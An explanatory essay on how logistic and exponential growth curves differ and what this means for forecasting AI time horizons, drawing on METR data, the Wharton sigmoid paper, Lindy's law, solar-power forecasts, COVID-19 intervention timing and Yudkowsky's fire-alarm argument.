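The standard model for growth that slows as it nears a limit is the logistic curve, also called a sigmoid. If K is the ceiling, T the doubling time at the start and m the date of the inflection point,

N(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/T))

At the inflection point the quantity is exactly half the ceiling. Well before it, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is close to the exponential K × 2^((t − m)/T). Dividing the logistic value by the exponential one gives

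logistic / exponential = 1 − N/K

The percentage by which the logistic curve falls below the exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. It is 1% below the exponential when it reaches 1% of the ceiling, and 10% below when it reaches 10%.

| Doublings from the inflection point | Exponential, as % of the ceiling | Logistic, as % of the ceiling | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
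| 7 before | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1% |
| 4 before | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6% |
| 3 before | 12.5 | 11.1 | 11% |
| 2 before | 25 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 before | 50 | 33 | 33% |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 after | 200 | 67 | 67% |
| 3 after | 800 | 89 | 89% |

For most of the rise, the difference between an exponential and an S-curve is smaller than the error in METR's measurements. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the interval extended down to 5.3, less than half of that. An S-curve falls that far below the exponential only after its inflection point, so a single measurement this imprecise could not reveal a slowdown until growth was already past its fastest. Measuring several models gives a better signal, but the early part of the curve contains almost no information about where the ceiling is.

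### How long a ceiling delays the crossing

Suppose the level that matters is x, and the ceiling K is higher than x. Measure time in doublings from the inflection point. The exponential reaches x when

K × 2^s = x, so s = log2(x/K)

The logistic curve reaches it when 2^s = x/(K − x), so s = log2(x/(K − x)). Subtracting the first time from the second gives the delay:

delay = log2(K/(K − x)) doublings

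| Ceiling | Delay in doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the level | 0.15 | about two weeks |
| 2 times the level | 1 | 3.6 months |
| 1.5 times the level | 1.6 | 5.7 months |
| 10% above the level | 3.5 | about a year |
| 1% above the level | 6.7 | two years |
| at or below the level | no crossing | no crossing |

A ceiling on AI capability makes little difference to when capability crosses a threshold, unless the ceiling is only just above that threshold. Growth might level off far above the threshold, so it is not enough to object that "exponentials always level off". The objection works if there is a reason to put the ceiling below the threshold, because then capability never reaches it.

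The formula is exact only for this S-curve, and growth can slow much more gradually. If the logarithm of the time horizon followed a logistic curve, for example, growth would begin to slow many doublings below the ceiling, and the delay could be far longer.

### The Wharton curve

In February 2026, three University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that growth in AI capability had already passed its inflection point. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best fit put the inflection point at June 6, 2025. METR had considered a logistic curve in 2025 and put the inflection point far in the future.

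Their second model treats a language model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the training introduced in 2024 that teaches it to reason at length before answering. Each follows its own logistic curve, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, the overall trend looked exponential because reasoning took off just as base models were leveling off, and growth will continue only if another breakthrough arrives in time.

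The single logistic curve fits the 15 horizons much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't rigorous. They scored the curves on the data used to fit them, and the logistic curve has an extra parameter. The logistic fit also minimizes errors in the horizon itself, while METR's line minimizes errors in its logarithm. Because the errors are squared, missing a two-hour horizon by 10% (12 minutes) counts 36 times as much in the logistic fit as missing GPT-4's four-minute horizon by half (2 minutes), so the last few models largely determine that fit.

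Later models soon passed the single curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, here around June 2025. The longest horizons then were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, which implies a ceiling between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded that, at about five hours. METR had measured it by mid-January, but the paper's 15 models don't include it. Opus 4.6 came out in the week before the paper's date, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was above the ceiling.

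The two-part model is harder to rule out. After both inflection points have passed, each part can at most double, so the horizon could never reach four times its June 2026 level. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, but only five months had gone by. The paper's mathematical result, for a simplified version with several equally spaced technologies, also fits the longer record poorly. The growth rate in that version drops each time a technology levels off, whereas METR's doubling time has shortened.

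Ge and colleagues presented the curves "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth," not as predictions, and they called continued exponential improvement plausible. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, keeps that stated aim but has a bolder subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially." The evidence through November 2026 contradicts that subtitle for time horizons, but not the narrower claim that a good fit to past data can't guarantee future growth. Their own curve is now a good example of that claim.

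### Alexander's rule

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) ranks the Wharton paper first in a "hall of fame" of forecasts that wrongly expected a trend to level off, ahead of official forecasts for solar power and birth rates. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends, but he thinks it is a mistake to assume that it ends at about the time someone analyzes it.

The best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it, as epidemiologists do when they know how many people are still susceptible. When nobody understands the cause well enough, Alexander proposes defaulting to Lindy's law, which says that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which gives another seven years.

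The reasoning assumes that the observer arrives at a random point in the trend's life. A trend that has lasted seven years will end within two more only if its whole life is shorter than nine years, so that the observer has arrived in the last two-ninths of it. The chance of that is

1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or 22%

In general, a trend that has lasted *a* years ends within the next *r* years with probability *r*/(*a* + *r*). Setting *r* equal to *a* gives 50%, so "about as long again" is the median remaining time. The average remaining time is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance that the trend will last extremely long.

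The answer depends heavily on when the trend began, and Alexander's own version of the rule counts from the last time the trend changed. Horizons have grown at their present pace only since about 2024. By that rule, a two-year-old trend has a 50% chance of ending within two more years, more than twice Alexander's figure. If the present pace ends, growth could return to doubling every seven months, or become even faster, instead of reaching a plateau.

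Alexander's example of a trend that leveled off is the airspeed record. He says each generation of engines improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. He adds that the last, the ramjet, reached about 3,500 kilometers an hour, and nobody had enough economic reason to go further. His details are slightly off. The SR-71 Blackbird, the spy plane that set the record at that speed in 1976, had turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed. The rocket-powered X-15 had flown about twice as fast in 1967, so the ceiling applies only to aircraft with air-breathing engines.

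Lindy's law would also have misled people about this record. By 1976 the record had been rising for about 70 years, so the rule would have given a 1.4% chance that it would stop rising within a year. It has now stood for half a century. One failure doesn't refute a rule that allows for rare failures, and picking the exact year a trend stopped is as selective as picking only forecasts that predicted an end too early. But the example shows how much depends on the first half of Alexander's advice. An aircraft engineer in 1976 who knew about overheating, fuel costs and military budgets could have made a much better forecast than the rule did.

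Alexander and the Wharton researchers see progress in nearly the same way, as a series of technologies that each level off. They disagree about whether to expect another one by default. The history of AI since 2019 supports Alexander so far, but there have been too few transitions from one technology to the next for either side to estimate reliably how likely another is.

### Four curves through the same points

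*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 post, is another reanalysis of METR's data that compares several possible futures. It uses a statistical model from educational testing to estimate each AI's ability and each task's difficulty together, and tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Ability here corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so if ability rises in a straight line over time, the time horizon is growing exponentially.

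The analysis compared four curves for the growth of ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law, and an S-curve that levels off. All four fitted the past about equally well. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). The table shows when each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. Some forecasters associate the 125-year horizon with fully automated programming.

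| Shape of ability over time | One month, central estimate | 125 years, central estimate | 125 years, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never | – |

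The step from one month to 125 years is 1,500-fold, or 10.6 doublings. The straight line takes 46 months to cover it and the quadratic takes 25. The three curves that keep rising reach the first level within ten months of one another and the second within two and a half years, and the S-curve differs from all of them. An interval for any single curve leaves out the possibility that the curve is the wrong one, which is the larger uncertainty here.

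A METR researcher objected in a comment that the post used only recent models, and that the alternatives would probably fit the record since 2019 less well. When the analysis was repeated with all the data, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, though none captured the change of pace around 2024. The post also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date, like von Foerster's formula for population. The data hardly changed the estimate of that date from the analyst's initial assumption, so they contained almost no information about it.

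Choosing among the curves therefore requires knowing what drives the growth. *METR Time Horizons*, the post that described the tenfold yearly growth, gives a reason to expect a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing they spent on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, and that share can't exceed 100%. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown so far.

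The main argument for the accelerating curves is that AI now helps to build its successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the assessment's central finding that Anthropic's internal capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of the increase but had no decisive evidence. The figure is a ratio of slopes, so it depends on each point of the index representing the same gain in capability. Outsiders can't judge the case themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

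## Why informed forecasters are surprised too, and how much warning a trend gives

Professional forecasters know how doubling works, but many still get exponential trends wrong. The owner of the yeast vat could understand the arithmetic perfectly and still have the wrong doubling time, misjudge how much the vat holds, or wrongly expect the yeast to stop growing before it reaches the rim.

An error in the doubling time matters more the further the trend has to go. If the trend is ten doublings below the level, a forecaster whose doubling time is 30% too long will predict the crossing three doublings too late. A forecaster who overestimates the level tenfold will be 3.3 doublings late however far the trend has to go, and one who thinks the trend will end below the level won't expect a crossing.

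### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra published predictions for the end of the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, including one for METR's 50% time horizon. The longest horizon at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate, the longest would reach just under 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. She gave a 20% chance to anything below 15 hours and a 20% chance to anything above about 40.

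Seven weeks later, Cotra, by then working at METR, judged this much too low. METR had put the new Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That estimate was very imprecise and she didn't take it literally, but she also looked at the model's results on the longest tasks. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it had solved 14 at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

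| | Time horizon | Doublings above Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, the leader in January | 4 hours 49 minutes | 0 |
| January forecast, 20th percentile | 15 hours | 1.6 |
| January forecast, median | 24 hours | 2.3 |
| January forecast, 80th percentile | about 40 hours | 3.1 |
| March guess | over 100 hours | over 4.4 |
| METR's highest figure in November | 27 hours | 2.5 |

Judged by METR's November figure, the January median was nearly right and the March guess was almost two doublings too high. The comparison is slightly unfair to the March guess because METR obtained the 27 hours on harder tasks than Cotra had in mind. Still, the record doesn't simply show an expert underestimating AI and then learning better.

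Cotra hadn't misunderstood exponential growth either. She assumed it in both forecasts, with a doubling time of about five months in January and a little over three months in March. One imprecise measurement was enough to make her switch to the faster pace.

Other specialists also came to expect faster progress at about that time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that within three months Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher raised their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to just under 30%.

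Nobody knows which time horizon would have large effects, but Cotra gives a reason to think it could be fairly low. A month-long software project can usually be split among several people, whereas an hour of debugging usually can't. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage others, and together they might complete projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because teams benefit when every member understands the whole project. If it did work, the time horizon needed for large effects would be about two weeks of human work instead of several years.

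### Two decades of solar forecasts

The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose outlooks many governments and researchers use as a reference, repeatedly underestimated solar power. According to *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017), the IEA predicted growth of 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, and actual growth averaged 38%. At 38% a year, capacity grows 25-fold in a decade, while at half that rate it grows less than sixfold. The IEA's outlooks from 2002 to 2010 predicted that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts (GW) of solar power in 2015, but the world added 50 GW, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017).

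Unearthed belongs to the campaign group Greenpeace, which had good reason to be optimistic about solar power. Yet Creutzig found that Greenpeace's scenarios were also too low. They assumed growth would soon slow to between 24% and 32% a year.

All these forecasters could calculate compound growth, but they didn't expect it to last. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest data and then projected roughly constant yearly installations. This means linear growth in total capacity, which many untrained participants in the experiments also expected. The IEA had a different reason for projecting it, because its main scenario counted only policies that governments had adopted or announced. Its projections for renewable energy as a whole were similar. After a record 153 GW of additions in 2015, it expected 148, 134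 and 131 GW in the next three years, according to Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed*.

Creutzig blames models that left out much of what drove the growth. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, and some homeowners paid extra for green technology. The cost of solar modules also fell by about 23% each time installed capacity doubled, which attracted more buyers and led to further doublings. At 38% growth a year, capacity doubles 4.6 times in a decade, enough to cut the cost by 70%.

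Then the growth in installations did stop. *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that yearly additions rose by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects additions to fall by 14% in 2026, to 547 GW, the first fall in more than a decade. The research firm BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, down from the 649 GW it forecast as late as August. Both attribute the fall mainly to China, where a 2025 reform forced solar and wind producers to sell their power on the open market for much less than before.

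This time the IEA had the direction right. In October 2025 it expected yearly installations to slow slightly between 2026 and 2028, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). But a forecaster who predicts a plateau every year will eventually be right, so one correct forecast is weak evidence that the method works.

Total solar capacity is still growing, and it passed 3,000 GW in early 2026. If the world keeps adding about 600 GW a year, close to what both organizations expect for 2030, the next doubling will take five years and the one after that ten, so the growth will no longer be exponential.

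### Counting the trends that stalled

The solar story is limited as a warning against doubting trends because people remember trends that continued more easily than trends that failed. Yearly solar additions fell in the same year that *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* used solar power as an example of a trend that outlasted its forecasts. The trends in the airspeed record and von Foerster's population curve also looked dependable until they stopped. A collection of famous forecasting errors can't show how often betting on a trend succeeds, because whoever compiled it already knew the outcomes.

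A fairer test fixes the questions in advance and counts every error. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this in 2022 with 169 participants, some of them experts in the relevant fields and others "superforecasters" with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened for the AI questions, and each group's median forecast for the other two.

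| Question | Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | gold-medal level in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| AI score on MATH, a mathematics test | higher than most expected | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | higher than most expected | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI score on QuALITY, a reading test | higher than most expected | 20.1% | 43.5% |
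| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO2 captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tons | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

Both groups underestimated AI and overestimated green technology. The experts' forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, which is almost six doublings. If it had been 60 times too low, it would probably have become a famous example of how people fail to understand exponential growth. The four AI results are also less independent than they look, because the same improvement in language models raised several of the scores.

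Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This is weaker support for extending trends than it seems, because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, and for those the two rules give nearly the same answer.

Smaller exercises also found errors in both directions. When Cotra scored her predictions for 2025, she found she had been too optimistic about nearly every AI benchmark and far too pessimistic about revenue. She had expected three leading AI companies to reach $17 billion a year, and they reached $30.5 billion. In an AI Futures Project survey, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI (*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*).

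Cotra also scored ten of her 2026 predictions early, with help from AI models. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she estimates that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, with a perfect score at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It was roughly on schedule in video and practical planning, and nobody had yet reported an AI organizing a wedding. She notes that she chose tasks easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

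The IEA's annual outlooks allow a similar check because they cover many quantities. Researchers at LUT University in Finland reviewed every outlook from 1993 to 2022 and reported in a pv magazine column that the forecasts of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar power were much too low. The researchers aren't neutral, since their own model has solar supplying most of the world's energy by 2050. But the contrast suggests that the IEA had particular trouble forecasting rapid growth.

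Focusing on missed forecasts also risks overlooking the level itself, since a technology can beat a forecast tenfold and still be too small to matter. Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power* objects that solar, despite its growth, remained a small fraction of the world's energy.

These records show that informed forecasters miss some exponential trends and expect others that never happen. They don't show how often a quantity that has been doubling for several years goes on to reach a given level, which someone deciding whether to prepare would most like to know.

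### How early a response has to start

Suppose a response takes a time P to prepare and has to be ready when a quantity reaches some level. With a doubling time of T, preparation must begin when the quantity is at

2^(−P/T)

of that level. With two years of preparation and a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate for time horizons, P/T is 6.7 and the starting point is about 1%.

| Doubling time | 6 months to prepare | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
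|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 31% | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 7 months | 55% | 30% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 2 years | 84% | 71% | 50% | 18% |
| 36 years | 99% | 98% | 96% | 91% |

The last row uses Bartlett's figure for world population growth in 1975. Growth that slow lets people wait to act until the quantity is close to the level they are worried about. At the rate in the first row, anyone who needs two years to respond has to act when the quantity is a hundredth of that level, and anyone who needs five years has to act when it is a hundred-thousandth.

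If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a month of work (167 hours) in about September 2027. A government that needed two years to prepare should have started in September 2025. The longest horizon METR had measured by then was GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, or 1.4% of a month of work, and few governments would have seen an AI's ability to do two-hour programming tasks as a reason to start preparing.

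All three sources of surprise shorten the warning. A planner who wanted 24 months to prepare and relied on METR's 2025 estimate of seven months per doubling would start when the quantity reached 9% of the threshold. At the faster pace, that leaves 12 months. A planner who had the right doubling time but overestimated the threshold tenfold would also have 12 months. One who expected the trend to stall might not prepare at all.

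Waiting for visible effects is even worse, especially when the response is steep. Under the drug-dose formula, with a doubling every 3.6 months, the effect grows from a tenth of its maximum to half in a little over 11 months if h is 1, and in less than three months if h is 4.

### One or two weeks in March 2020

Early in an epidemic, a short delay in imposing restrictions can lead to many more deaths. Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University simulated the spread of COVID-19 across US counties in spring 2020, then reran the simulation with the same restrictions starting one or two weeks earlier. Lab Manager's *The Impact of Social Distancing during COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that starting one week earlier would have meant 32,335 fewer deaths by May 3, and starting two weeks earlier 59,351 fewer. The country had recorded about 65,000 deaths by then, so starting one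 week earlier would have prevented roughly half of them, and two weeks about nine in ten.

The simulation assumes that officials could have acted earlier and that people would have complied just as well when the danger was less visible. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that both are simplifications. Counting deaths only up to a fixed date also overstates the lasting benefit if acting earlier would only have postponed some infections.

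*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* compared regions and found that the exact timing of an order had only a modest association, about one day, with how long cases took to peak, though regions that acted late did take noticeably longer. This doesn't directly contradict the simulation, because the study measured the time to the peak rather than the number of deaths.

US cases were doubling about every three days that March. At that pace, if a measure takes two weeks to organize, officials have to start when cases are at 4% of the level at which it must take effect. If infections also take nine days to appear in the statistics, the published count is three doublings out of date, and officials have to start when it is at 0.5% of that level.

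*Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that waiting to learn more about a disease before choosing a response sometimes brings the greatest benefit. But it adds that an epidemic growing as fast as early COVID-19 leaves effectively no time to wait.

### Will there be a fire alarm for AI?

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that there will be no clear sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close, although many people would rather wait for one. AGI usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.

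Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted to the smoke or reported it. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky concludes that people hesitate more from fear of looking foolish than from doubt about the fire. He argues that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that the others do, so it becomes acceptable to leave.

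In his view, signs of AGI will always be ambiguous, like the smoke. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people could say that chess was easier than they had thought. The public can't rely on experts to see AGI coming either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939, Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one.

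Estimates from AI researchers also depended heavily on the question. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 researchers that estimated a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. For automating every occupation, the estimate was 121 years. A reader commenting on the essay suggests, as a partial explanation, that the group asked about occupations had first estimated dates for a series of individual occupations and may have pushed the last date back to stay consistent.

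The examples of Wright and Fermi have the same weakness as lists of trends that beat the forecasts, because both men were about to succeed. Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "fifty years" when it was true, but he argues that the two situations feel the same to the people in them. Another reader compares this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up, so a forecaster can be surprised without making a mistake.

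A doubling quantity differs from the die because anyone can watch it approach a threshold. AI had no measure like the time horizon when Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, but it has one now. People still don't agree on which level counts, and events since then have largely supported him on that point. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as proposed signs that AI has since passed without most people concluding that AGI was imminent. It suggests that a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad could serve as an alarm if people agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AI reached that level in July 2025 without any such agreement.

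In the most practical reply, a reader points out that people obey fire alarms because they have practiced since childhood. On this view, a government or company could choose a somewhat arbitrary milestone, decide in advance what to do when AI reaches it, and rehearse. The milestone wouldn't have to be strong evidence, since Yudkowsky himself says a fire alarm isn't. He partly anticipates this reply in his essay. He expects any two people who propose an alarm to choose different ones. He also doubts that institutions that ignore a distant danger will respond well to an uncertain sign of a near one, and the reply doesn't show that they would.

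### The cost of acting too early

Yudkowsky can't remember ever leaving a building for a fire alarm and finding a real fire. He leaves anyway, because it takes only a few minutes. Suppose preparing costs C dollars and would prevent a loss of B dollars if the threshold is crossed. Preparing is then worthwhile on average when the probability of the crossing is above C/B. If the cost is a tenth of the loss, preparing pays off even when almost nine alarms in ten are false. This rule doesn't account for the fact that people may stop responding after repeated false alarms.

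Chinese solar manufacturers show how expensive a wrong bet on growth can be, because they can't get back the money they spent on factories. Slav (2026) reports in *China's Solar Boom Hits A Wall As Industry Losses Mount* that Jinko Solar, JA Solar and Tongwei all lost money in the first half of 2026 because the industry had built more factories than it needed. China installed 72 GW of solar in those six months, down from 212 GW a year earlier. Developers had rushed to finish projects before the 2025 reform, which made the fall look steeper, and US tariffs also hurt exports.

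Preparing for a threshold rarely requires spending all the money at the start. Suppose a two-year program consists of 18 months of planning and six months of construction. If the trend doubles every 3.6 months, planning has to start when it reaches 1% of the threshold, but construction can wait until 31%. By then the planners will have seen five more doublings. If the trend stalls before then, they lose only the cost of the plans.
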